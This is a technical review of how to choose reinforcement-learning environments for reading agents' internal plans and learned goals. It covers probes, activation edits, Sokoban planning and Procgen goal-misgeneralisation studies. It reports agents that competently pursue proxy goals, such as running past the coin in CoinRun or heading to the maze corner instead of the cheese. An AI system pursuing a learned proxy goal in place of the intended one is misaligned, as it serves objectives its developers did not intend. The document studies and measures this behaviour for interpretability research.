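# Choosing environments that reveal a trained agent's internal plans and learned goals

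## What an environment must provide for plans and goals to be read from a network

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial, error and reward. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and language models. An agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights, so the finished program comes with no explanation of how it works. People who may have to rely on it will especially want to know whether the network works out a course of action before it acts, and what outcome its actions serve. Researchers usually study these questions in small games, and the choice of game strongly affects what they can find out.

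### Training by reward, and what behaviour leaves open

Such a game is an environment, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward. One generated layout, such as a single maze, is a level. At each step the agent receives an observation, the network turns it into a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. The mapping from observations to action probabilities is the agent's policy. For example, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8×8 mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, lost 0.1 points on each step that didn't reach it, and had at most 200 steps.

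The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. This raises the expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a little below 1, makes earlier reward count for more. A model-free agent has no built-in simulator of its environment and no built-in search, so if it looks ahead, it learned to do so during training.

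The return in that formula depends only on what the agent does, and the formula has no term for plans or goals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on networks' inner workings, that very different computations can produce the same behavior. One maze-solving network might trace routes internally while another applies rules of thumb, but an observer would see the same behavior on every level where both succeed.

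Goals are no easier to infer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps missing a target may have another goal or may be bad at the task. An agent that keeps hitting the target may also be pursuing another goal that produces the same behaviour. The paper grants that behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal if the agent saw everything relevant, acted optimally and generalised perfectly, and if the observer were free to design the test environments. A small game can let the agent see everything relevant and let the observer design the tests, but nothing guarantees that the agent will play optimally or generalise perfectly.

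An agent can fail in two ways on levels unlike those it was trained on. It may lose its competence, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, like the agent that ran to the end of each level because the coin had always been there during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Its formal test compares how probable the agent's path on the new levels is under a mixture of reward-seeking policies and under a mixture of policies that do not seek reward. If the path is more probable on average under the reward-seeking mixture while the intended reward stays low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

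According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorises action sequences and stops acting competently when the levels change. There must also be a proxy, a second goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition guarantees the failure, because the goal an agent learns depends on what its architecture and training algorithm make easy to learn. A proxy is often easier to learn because its cues are simpler or its rewards more frequent.

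### Plans and search

Researchers have two working definitions of planning for agents without a built-in simulator. One, from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), requires that an agent form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. Older definitions required an explicit model of the world. This one allows any means of prediction, so it can apply to a model-free agent.

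*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representing a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model m can predict the agent's action aₖ in a later state sₖ from that state and the network's present activations zₜ, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ). Second, editing zₜ changes the later actions to match m's new predictions. Search is a separate and stronger claim, that the network generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

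A network that stores a single route and follows it has a plan but does not search. By Bush and colleagues' definition, it would also have to evaluate that route to count as planning. The distinction matters because the two groups studied near-identical networks in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and one reported signs of evaluation while the other, with low confidence, found no search. Decoding a route from a network supports the claim that it has a plan, but claims that it evaluates plans or searches need separate evidence.

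### Probes and causal interventions

Decoding a route requires a probe, a much simpler model that researchers train on the agent's activations. A linear probe takes an activation vector h, computes Wh + b, and converts the result into a predicted label. Researchers run the agent for many episodes and record h at each step with the correct label, such as the direction in which the agent will next enter a given square. They fit W and b on some of the records and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the activations.

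A probe's accuracy in predicting a label does not show that the network had worked the label out. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extract a good deal even from random features, and a flexible probe can memorise its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) suggests training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which the probe can only learn by itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones is weak evidence that the network had worked the real labels out. In games, it matters at least as much to compare the results with those of matching probes trained on the raw picture of the board, as Bush and colleagues did, because a good part of an agent's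 future path may be obvious from the layout alone.

A network may hold information that plays no part in its decisions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, computes the intermediate values i + j, i + j + k and k, and sums them with weights 0, 1 and 0 to produce its output. For the input (2, 3, 4), the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9 because its weight is zero.

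That last step, changing a value and watching the output, is a causal intervention, and it turns a probe's reading into evidence about behaviour. One version deletes information. If w is the direction that the probe reads, the researcher removes the part of the activation vector h along w by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour afterwards is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Another version inserts information. Bush and colleagues add the probe's direction for a chosen label to the activations at a chosen square. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a set level α, which gives h + (w/‖w‖²)·max(0, α − h·w). With α = 5, the same h becomes (5, 4). A third version, activation patching, copies the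 relevant component from a run in which the property holds into a run in which it does not. A large enough change in any direction can disturb an agent, so a fair test compares the intervention with a random change of equal size.

### A worked example on a 5×5 grid

An agent moves Left, Right, Up or Down on an open 5×5 grid, where squares are labeled (column, row) and row 1 is at the bottom. A move into the edge or a wall leaves the agent in place. In training, the rewarded object is always at (5,5), so "reach the object" and "reach the top-right corner" lead to the same moves from every square. The two goals can't be distinguished from training episodes, however many there are. For the test, the researcher moves the object to (1,1) and starts the agent at (3,1).

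Breadth-first search gives the correct answers. It marks the target 0, the target's open neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable square has a distance. Below, the first number in each cell is the distance to the object at (1,1) and the second is the distance to the corner at (5,5).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
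| Row 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 8 / 0 |
| Row 4 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Row 3 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 / 7 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| Row 1 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 7 | 2 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 |

The start square is labelled 2 / 6. Left leads to 1 / 7, while Up and Right both lead to 3 / 5, so the shortest route to the object starts with Left and the shortest routes to the corner start with Up or Right. The two numbers add up to 8 on every square, so any step toward one target is a step away from the other, and the agent's moves distinguish the two goals wherever it stands. If the object were instead at (5,3), 6 of the 15 shortest routes from (3,1) to the corner would pass over it, and an agent heading for the corner could easily be mistaken for one seeking the object.

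This test reveals nothing about planning. A greedy rule can look just one move ahead, ignore walls, and choose the move that ends closest to the target, counting columns plus rows. In an open grid, that count equals the breadth-first distance, so the rule is optimal from every square. Now suppose a network represents only the agent's position, using 25 units of which exactly one is active. If the target stays fixed and the agent breaks ties in a fixed way, its entire future route depends only on its position. Any label that depends only on position is a linear function of those 25 activations, so a linear probe would decode the route perfectly even though the network doesn't represent it.

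This changes if a wall blocks column 2 from row 1 up to row h, with the object still at (1,1) and the agent at (3,1). Moving left now runs into the wall, and every move that changes the agent's position increases the count, so the greedy rule keeps the agent at the start. The shortest solution goes up, over and down, and takes 2h + 2 moves. An agent that compared move sequences by the greedy count at their end would have to look 2h + 1 moves ahead before the detour was strictly better than standing still. This number is the planning depth, which is how far ahead the agent must look to choose its current move correctly. Raising the wall from one square to four increases the planning depth from 3 to 9.

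Planning depth differs from solution length. Crossing the open grid from (5,5) to (1,1) takes 8 moves but needs a planning depth of only 1, while getting round a one-square wall takes 4 moves and needs a planning depth of 3.

The wall also means that the agent must move Up from (3,1) to reach the object. Up is also one of the moves toward the corner, so the first move no longer distinguishes the two goals. With h = 4, the routes need not separate until (3,5), where the agent must go Left to reach the object and Right to reach the corner. Flipping the test level vertically while keeping the proxy corner at (5,5) fixes this. The object is then at (1,5), the agent starts at (3,5), and the wall occupies rows 2 to 5 of column 2. The agent must now start by moving Down to reach the object or Right to reach the corner, and the greedy rule for the object still fails.

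### Five criteria and how to check them

An environment has adjustable planning depth if its designer can change a setting, such as the height of a wall, and compute how much the required look-ahead changes. The required look-ahead always depends on how the agent evaluates the last position it considers, so the designer must also state that evaluation rule. A fixed layout is not enough, however much look-ahead it requires, because a network can memorise the right move for each square. The levels must vary enough that the network encounters new ones.

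Popular benchmarks often don't require an agent to plan its later moves. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact tables of states and rewards for 155 deterministic environments, many of them shortened Atari games. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by following a simple rule: choose the action with the best average score if all later moves are random. The rule was optimal in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a standard training algorithm, solved optimally. High scores in such environments are weak evidence that an agent plans ahead. The paper defines the effective horizon as the smallest value of k + log_A m that suffices to find the best policy, where k is the number of moves searched exhaustively, m is the number of random playouts from each end point and A is the number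 of actions. It measures how hard an environment is to learn, and only its k component resembles planning depth. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. In a maze, an agent can usually undo a wrong step by stepping back. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. With the rewards that Taufeeque and colleagues used, two wasted steps lose 0.2 points, while making the level unsolvable forfeits the 10-point bonus for finishing. If an agent can correct its mistakes as it goes, training puts little pressure on it to develop foresight. Irreversible mistakes add that pressure, because the agent earns more by working out the route before the first push.

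To compute ground-truth plans, researchers need an algorithm, separate from the network, that finds an optimal action sequence quickly enough to run on thousands of levels. Without one, a researcher who decodes a strange route cannot tell whether the agent planned badly or the probe misread its plan, or whether the agent has a different goal or lacks skill. Ideally the algorithm returns every optimal move in every state, since an agent that departs from one shortest path may be following another. Some games require far more computation than others.

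| Task | Method | Cost of exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| n×n grid, with or without walls | Breadth-first search | One visit to each of at most n² squares gives the distance from all of them |
| Sokoban, 8×8 playing area, four boxes | A* search | A few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor |
| Sokoban on boards of any size | No fast general method known | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess | Exact tables for endgames with few pieces | No exact solution for most positions |

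A* explores the most promising partial solutions first. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose timings are in the table, guided the search using the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. An empty 8×8 board allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, compared with 64 for a player alone. At one minute per level, solving 50,000 levels would take about 35 days on a single processor, which is manageable because the levels can easily be split among many processors. General Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but this result concerns how difficulty grows with the board and doesn't prevent small boards from being solved. For most chess positions, researchers must rely on a strong chess program's evaluation, and a move that conflicts with it isn't necessarily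 an error.

Designers can check whether goals are separable level by level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the true goal. Its example, a maze in which a mouse's cheese usually lies in one corner, is close to the grid above. Training should consist almost wholly of non-distinguishing levels, and testing should use distinguishing ones. One of the paper's theorems makes "almost" precise. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still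 meet this stopping criterion. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it.

The definition requires only that *some* proxy-seeking policy fall short, so a level like the one with the object at (5,3) can satisfy it and still be a poor test. The stricter check is whether the agent will visit a square where none of the proxy's optimal moves is also optimal for the true goal. The agent must also stay competent in the new levels. Brown and Young placed two objects in each test maze and recorded how often the agent reached each one first and how often it reached neither, which keeps incompetence from being mistaken for a preference. If no level separates the candidate goals, behaviour cannot show which one the agent learned, and a probe for one may be detecting the other.

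To test whether a network's plan improves with more computation, researchers need an environment that stays still while the network computes, which rules out moving enemies and running clocks. They also need an architecture that can repeat its computation. A recurrent network carries its activations forward and can run its layers several times before each move; each repetition is an internal tick. The Sokoban networks of both groups run three layers three times, which gives nine layers of successive computation per move. Researchers can also insert thinking steps, in which the network receives an unchanged observation and computes without acting. They can then vary the number of thinking steps and record whether the agent solves more levels and whether its decoded plan gets closer to what it finally does. A feedforward network passes each observation once through a fixed stack of layers,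 so repeating the observation produces the same output. Such a network may well contain a plan, but researchers can only follow it from layer to layer and cannot test whether more time improves it.

Training time depends on the number of environment steps, how long each step takes, and the number of seeds, meaning repeat runs from different random starting weights. With a single run, nobody can tell whether a result is a regular product of the environment or an accident of that run. Brown and Young trained each stage for 3 million steps. Their first 108 agents, some of them made by retraining copies of earlier ones, took 324 million steps in total. Bush and colleagues trained their main Sokoban agent for 250 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained each network for 2.003 billion steps and used five seeds per architecture, or about 10 billion steps per architecture. They rewrote Sokoban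 in C++ because training time also depends on the simulator's speed. At an illustrative 10,000 steps a second, one maze stage takes five minutes and one 2.003-billion-step Sokoban run takes about 56 hours. All 108 maze agents together used about a sixth of the steps in that one Sokoban run, few enough for researchers to vary the training goal systematically and see which results recur.

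## Procgen: the coin at the end of the level and the cheese in the corner

The agent that ran past the coin to the end of each level was playing CoinRun, one of 16 video games in a collection called Procgen. CoinRun and a Procgen maze with a piece of cheese in it gave researchers their first detailed evidence about the goals that trained agents learn. Most of that work dates from 2020 to 2024. Newer studies mostly use smaller, purpose-built mazes, but many of their questions come from the work on these two games.

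### The games and the standard agent

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen to measure whether agents learn skills that carry over to new levels. A program generates each level from a random number, which fixes the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, then shuffled the sequence and found that the agents had become competent at the first several levels but had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even without a fixed order, agents overfitted small sets of levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

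The agent's input is a 64×64 colour image. Its network is convolutional, so each layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The standard design is taken from an earlier system, IMPALA, but omits the recurrent part, so the network is feedforward. Cobbe and colleagues found that recurrent agents scored about the same, because the default games need little or no memory. Their standard training run of 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

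In the maze game, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The generator starts with separate rooms, goes through the walls between them in random order, and removes a wall only if the rooms on either side are not yet connected. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

### Four tests of which goal an agent learned

Langosco and colleagues changed these games so that two goals would lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior at test. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 GPU-hours.

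| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Coin in a random reachable place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
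| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the keys-and-chests game, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each opening uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent benefited from picking up every one. During testing, half the keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to get them. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

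An agent running to the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin did influence them to some extent. When the generator placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for it far more often at test. Ignoring the coin would have lost an agent at most about 2 per cent of the available reward in training, so even that small loss was enough to change how the trained agents behaved.

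Moving the coin away from the end of the level did not show whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going right every time.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which helps judge those moves by predicting future reward. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just before the wall, and across 950 images the coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor from the same training run had learned to head right, so a probe that read a "goal" from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

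Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on a 20×20 grid. Paths that led directly to the old goal position were assigned a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers scripted both kinds of path themselves, so the result shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

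### The decision square

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. For network *n*, the generator placed the cheese at random within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network with *n* = 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Going to the corner wasn't quite enough to earn the reward during training, because the mouse also had to find the cheese there. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes toward the corner, and in certain mazes to neither.

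Because the maze has no loops, the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin the same way and never rejoin after they split. Mini and colleagues call the place where they split the decision square. Until the mouse reaches that square, its moves are the same for both goals, and its choice there shows which goal it is pursuing. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

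They ran the mouse through 10,000 random mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Its inputs were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of held-out runs, and the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

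Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The improvement over the baseline supports this. They also argue that seeing the cheese nearby draws the mouse toward it, because straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would affect an optimal agent's behavior.

The evidence for that second claim is weaker. Dropping the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from the regression lowers accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Repeating the regression on 13 of Langosco's networks gave this distance a weight of zero in three of them and a slightly positive weight in another. The other two distances had negative weights in all 13.

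### Editing the cheese channels

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and watched a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations. In 11 of the channels, a patch of positive activation moved with the cheese.

They tested these channels by activation patching, which here meant replacing the channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

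A second measurement gave the hypothesis weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, swapping these channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26 per cent with it in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Mini and colleagues say it is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. The average also includes many squares where the cheese's position hardly matters.

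Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse to another square by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at that square's position. They scored the edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. With the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 over all the squares of 13×13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. These scores are per step, so if every move has a probability of 0.647, the mouse completes a ten-step route without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

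The cheese vector is an edit to the whole layer. Write A(c, p) for the layer's activations with cheese at c and the mouse at p, and A(∅, p) for its activations without cheese. The vector is

v = A(c, start) − A(∅, start).

At the start square, subtracting v from A(c, start) gives exactly A(∅, start), so the network must behave as if the cheese were absent. This may not hold at other squares, because v comes from the start square. Mini and colleagues still subtracted the same v wherever the mouse stood. In tests on 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square, while adding v had no effect.

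They built a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version whose open squares reached further into that corner. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

### A location or a goal?

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. But channel 55 may encode only the cheese's location, not a tendency to go there. In that case, the edit would give the rest of the network a false location for the cheese without changing the goal.

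A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally wherever the cheese is. Changing where the cheese appears to be is then one way to change the motivation. In this view, any motivation consists, on close inspection, of simple operations that don't look like motivation. The critic answered that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to control a more capable agent, whose plans could depend on its beliefs in complicated ways, and the team member agreed.

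The reply defines the term but leaves the factual question open. The cheese vector's behaviour fits the objection rather well. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did nothing, which also makes sense because the network had already detected the cheese. The question is hard to settle in the maze because the cheese is the only object there. A better test would include objects that the agent detects but isn't currently pursuing.

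A later analysis of the same network looked at the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the move. Several channels there correspond to directions. Strong activation in channel 73, for example, goes with moving right. When this channel was strongly active and the mouse stood at a decision square, the cheese lay to the right in 98 per cent of mazes with cheese in the usual 5×5 region, but in only 33 per cent of mazes with cheese elsewhere. In the other 67 per cent, right was the way to the corner. The mouse moved right in 98 per cent of cases in both groups of mazes.

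Channel 121 does the same for moving up. The mouse seldom needs to go up when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner. In 1,000 such mazes, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. So the misgeneralisation was already present in these channels before the final layers chose a move.

The mouse might also have been going to the corner as a step toward the cheese, which would be a kind of plan. Trim and Grayston tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), using a maze where the mouse was already in the top-right corner and the cheese was to the left. The network gave moving left a probability below 10 per cent and moving down about 51 per cent. This is evidence against such a plan, but it comes from only one maze.

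### Colour, shape and the random seed

In many trials, the agent may have chosen the yellow gem over the red line because it couldn't see the line, rather than because it preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed this problem when they reran the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each frame at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

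Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with a fixed 5×5 maze, no dead ends and purely coloured objects. This cut training time from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80 per cent of trials as a full preference for it.

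They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which also set the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain this difference.

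Their explanation starts from the fact that the network receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
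| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and the reward doesn't favour any of these. An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If it is offered a green line instead, it can see both objects and may choose the line because its shape is familiar. An apparent preference for colour may therefore depend on which grid the agent happened to use.

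When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line, their preferences split roughly evenly. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. One preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the other, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, fit the explanation less well. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of them chose each, and the researchers could not say why.

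They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of these competent agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with five seeds would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent.

### What pixels cost the interpreter

An agent that sees pixels must learn to recognise objects before it can pursue them, and researchers must understand how it recognises them before they can identify anything like a goal. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied this recognition in a CoinRun agent with five convolutional layers, trained for about 2 billion steps. They began with a standard technique that adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. This often produces recognisable patterns in networks that classify photographs, but in the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour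 in every layer after the first. Adding noise to the images and randomly generating the artwork didn't help.

Hilton and colleagues think the game requires too little of the agent's vision. A few pixels in a certain arrangement are enough to identify an object, and a network that relies on such shortcuts behaves unpredictably on images unlike those in the game. They had more success collecting frames from play that strongly activated particular combinations of channels. In the third layer, these combinations responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms. They found the other four layers much harder to interpret.

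They then edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other abilities did not measurably change. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edited network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the maze network had information about the cheese in more than 11 channels.

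Hilton and colleagues also found that training on more varied levels made networks easier to interpret. Two researchers independently rated eight features in each of several agents. Depending on the rater and the run, they judged 4 to 53 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and the team calls its hypothesis that varied levels lead to interpretable features highly unproven. If it holds, generated levels help the interpreter as well as the agent, but only with the features that vary, which in CoinRun are mostly the layouts and not the visual patterns.

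### Several objects at once, and smaller mazes

Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make keys and chests, has several objects, unlike the cheese maze. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks and reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, uses this game to follow up Mini and colleagues' work. Its author trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, for about 800 million steps. When the locks were removed so that the agent could go straight to the gem, the agent still took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials.

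Mini and colleagues found channels devoted to the cheese, but in Heist the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. The objects hadn't moved and the agent could still find its way, so this looks more like a change of target than the cheese edits do. But such a large shift pushes the network outside its normal range, and the author cautions that it may bypass the mechanism that normally selects the target.

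In another test, setting activations to zero over part of the maze kept the agent out of that part, whichever object was there. This suggests that the activations form a map of places worth visiting. Linear probes trained to identify the current target reached 99.3 per cent accuracy in the third layer. But the keys come in a fixed order, so a probe could do well just by detecting which keys remain. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network.

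Other researchers have studied the corner problem in their own environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a version of the cheese maze with a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, and used the shortest path to calculate the best possible return. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) simplifies the maze further, to an 11×11 area. The cheese can be anywhere in a chosen share α of the levels, and is always in the top-left corner in the rest, so α controls how much evidence training contains against the corner being the goal. Brown and Young studied the question of colour and shape in their 8×8 mazes.

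### How Procgen meets the five criteria

Procgen is strongest at separating goals. With a small change to the generator, two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour at test, while the rest of the game stays the same. But each maze level contains at most one decision square, so it yields at most one informative choice. The wall in CoinRun and the colour grids in the maze also show that an environment can separate the two goals a researcher has in mind without separating others.

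Ground-truth plans are easy to compute in the maze environment. The largest maze has 169 rooms and 168 openings between them, so breadth-first search visits at most 337 squares. Any detour is easy to spot because there is only one direct route between any two squares. Plans are much harder to compute in CoinRun, where an exact search would have to track speeds, jumps and moving enemies.

Training one agent in the original maze takes a manageable 40 GPU-hours, but training 100 would take 4,000. Training 100 agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's version would take about 67.

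The games give an agent little reason to look ahead. Cobbe and colleagues say that success depends mainly on recognising important objects and responding with the right movements. Larger mazes tend to have longer routes and deeper dead ends, but the generator has no setting for planning depth, so a researcher would have to measure it in each maze and select suitable ones. Mistakes in the maze also have little effect on reward. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a wrong turn that wasted 20 steps reduced the agent's reward by only about 2 per cent. The channels that researchers identified in the maze network hold a location or a next move, not a sequence of future actions.

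Unlike the recurrent agents that play Sokoban, the standard feedforward network cannot take more time over a decision. The maze would allow extra time, since nothing moves until the mouse does.

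## Small mazes with coloured shapes: separating goal features across hundreds of agents

The Procgen studies showed individual agents pursuing the wrong goal, but gave little evidence about why training had produced that goal and not another. Brown and Young approached this question by trying to predict which objects an agent would go for in mazes unlike any it had seen, given the goals in its training history. This required hundreds of agents whose histories differed in known ways, and an environment where each agent took little compute to train.

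### Twelve goals and 298 agents

The generator creates 8×8 mazes by making each square a wall with probability 0.2. It discards any maze with an open square that the agent can't reach, and places the agent and the goal object at random. The agent sees the whole maze as a 128×128 colour image. Its network is feedforward, with three convolutional layers and 4.8 million weights.

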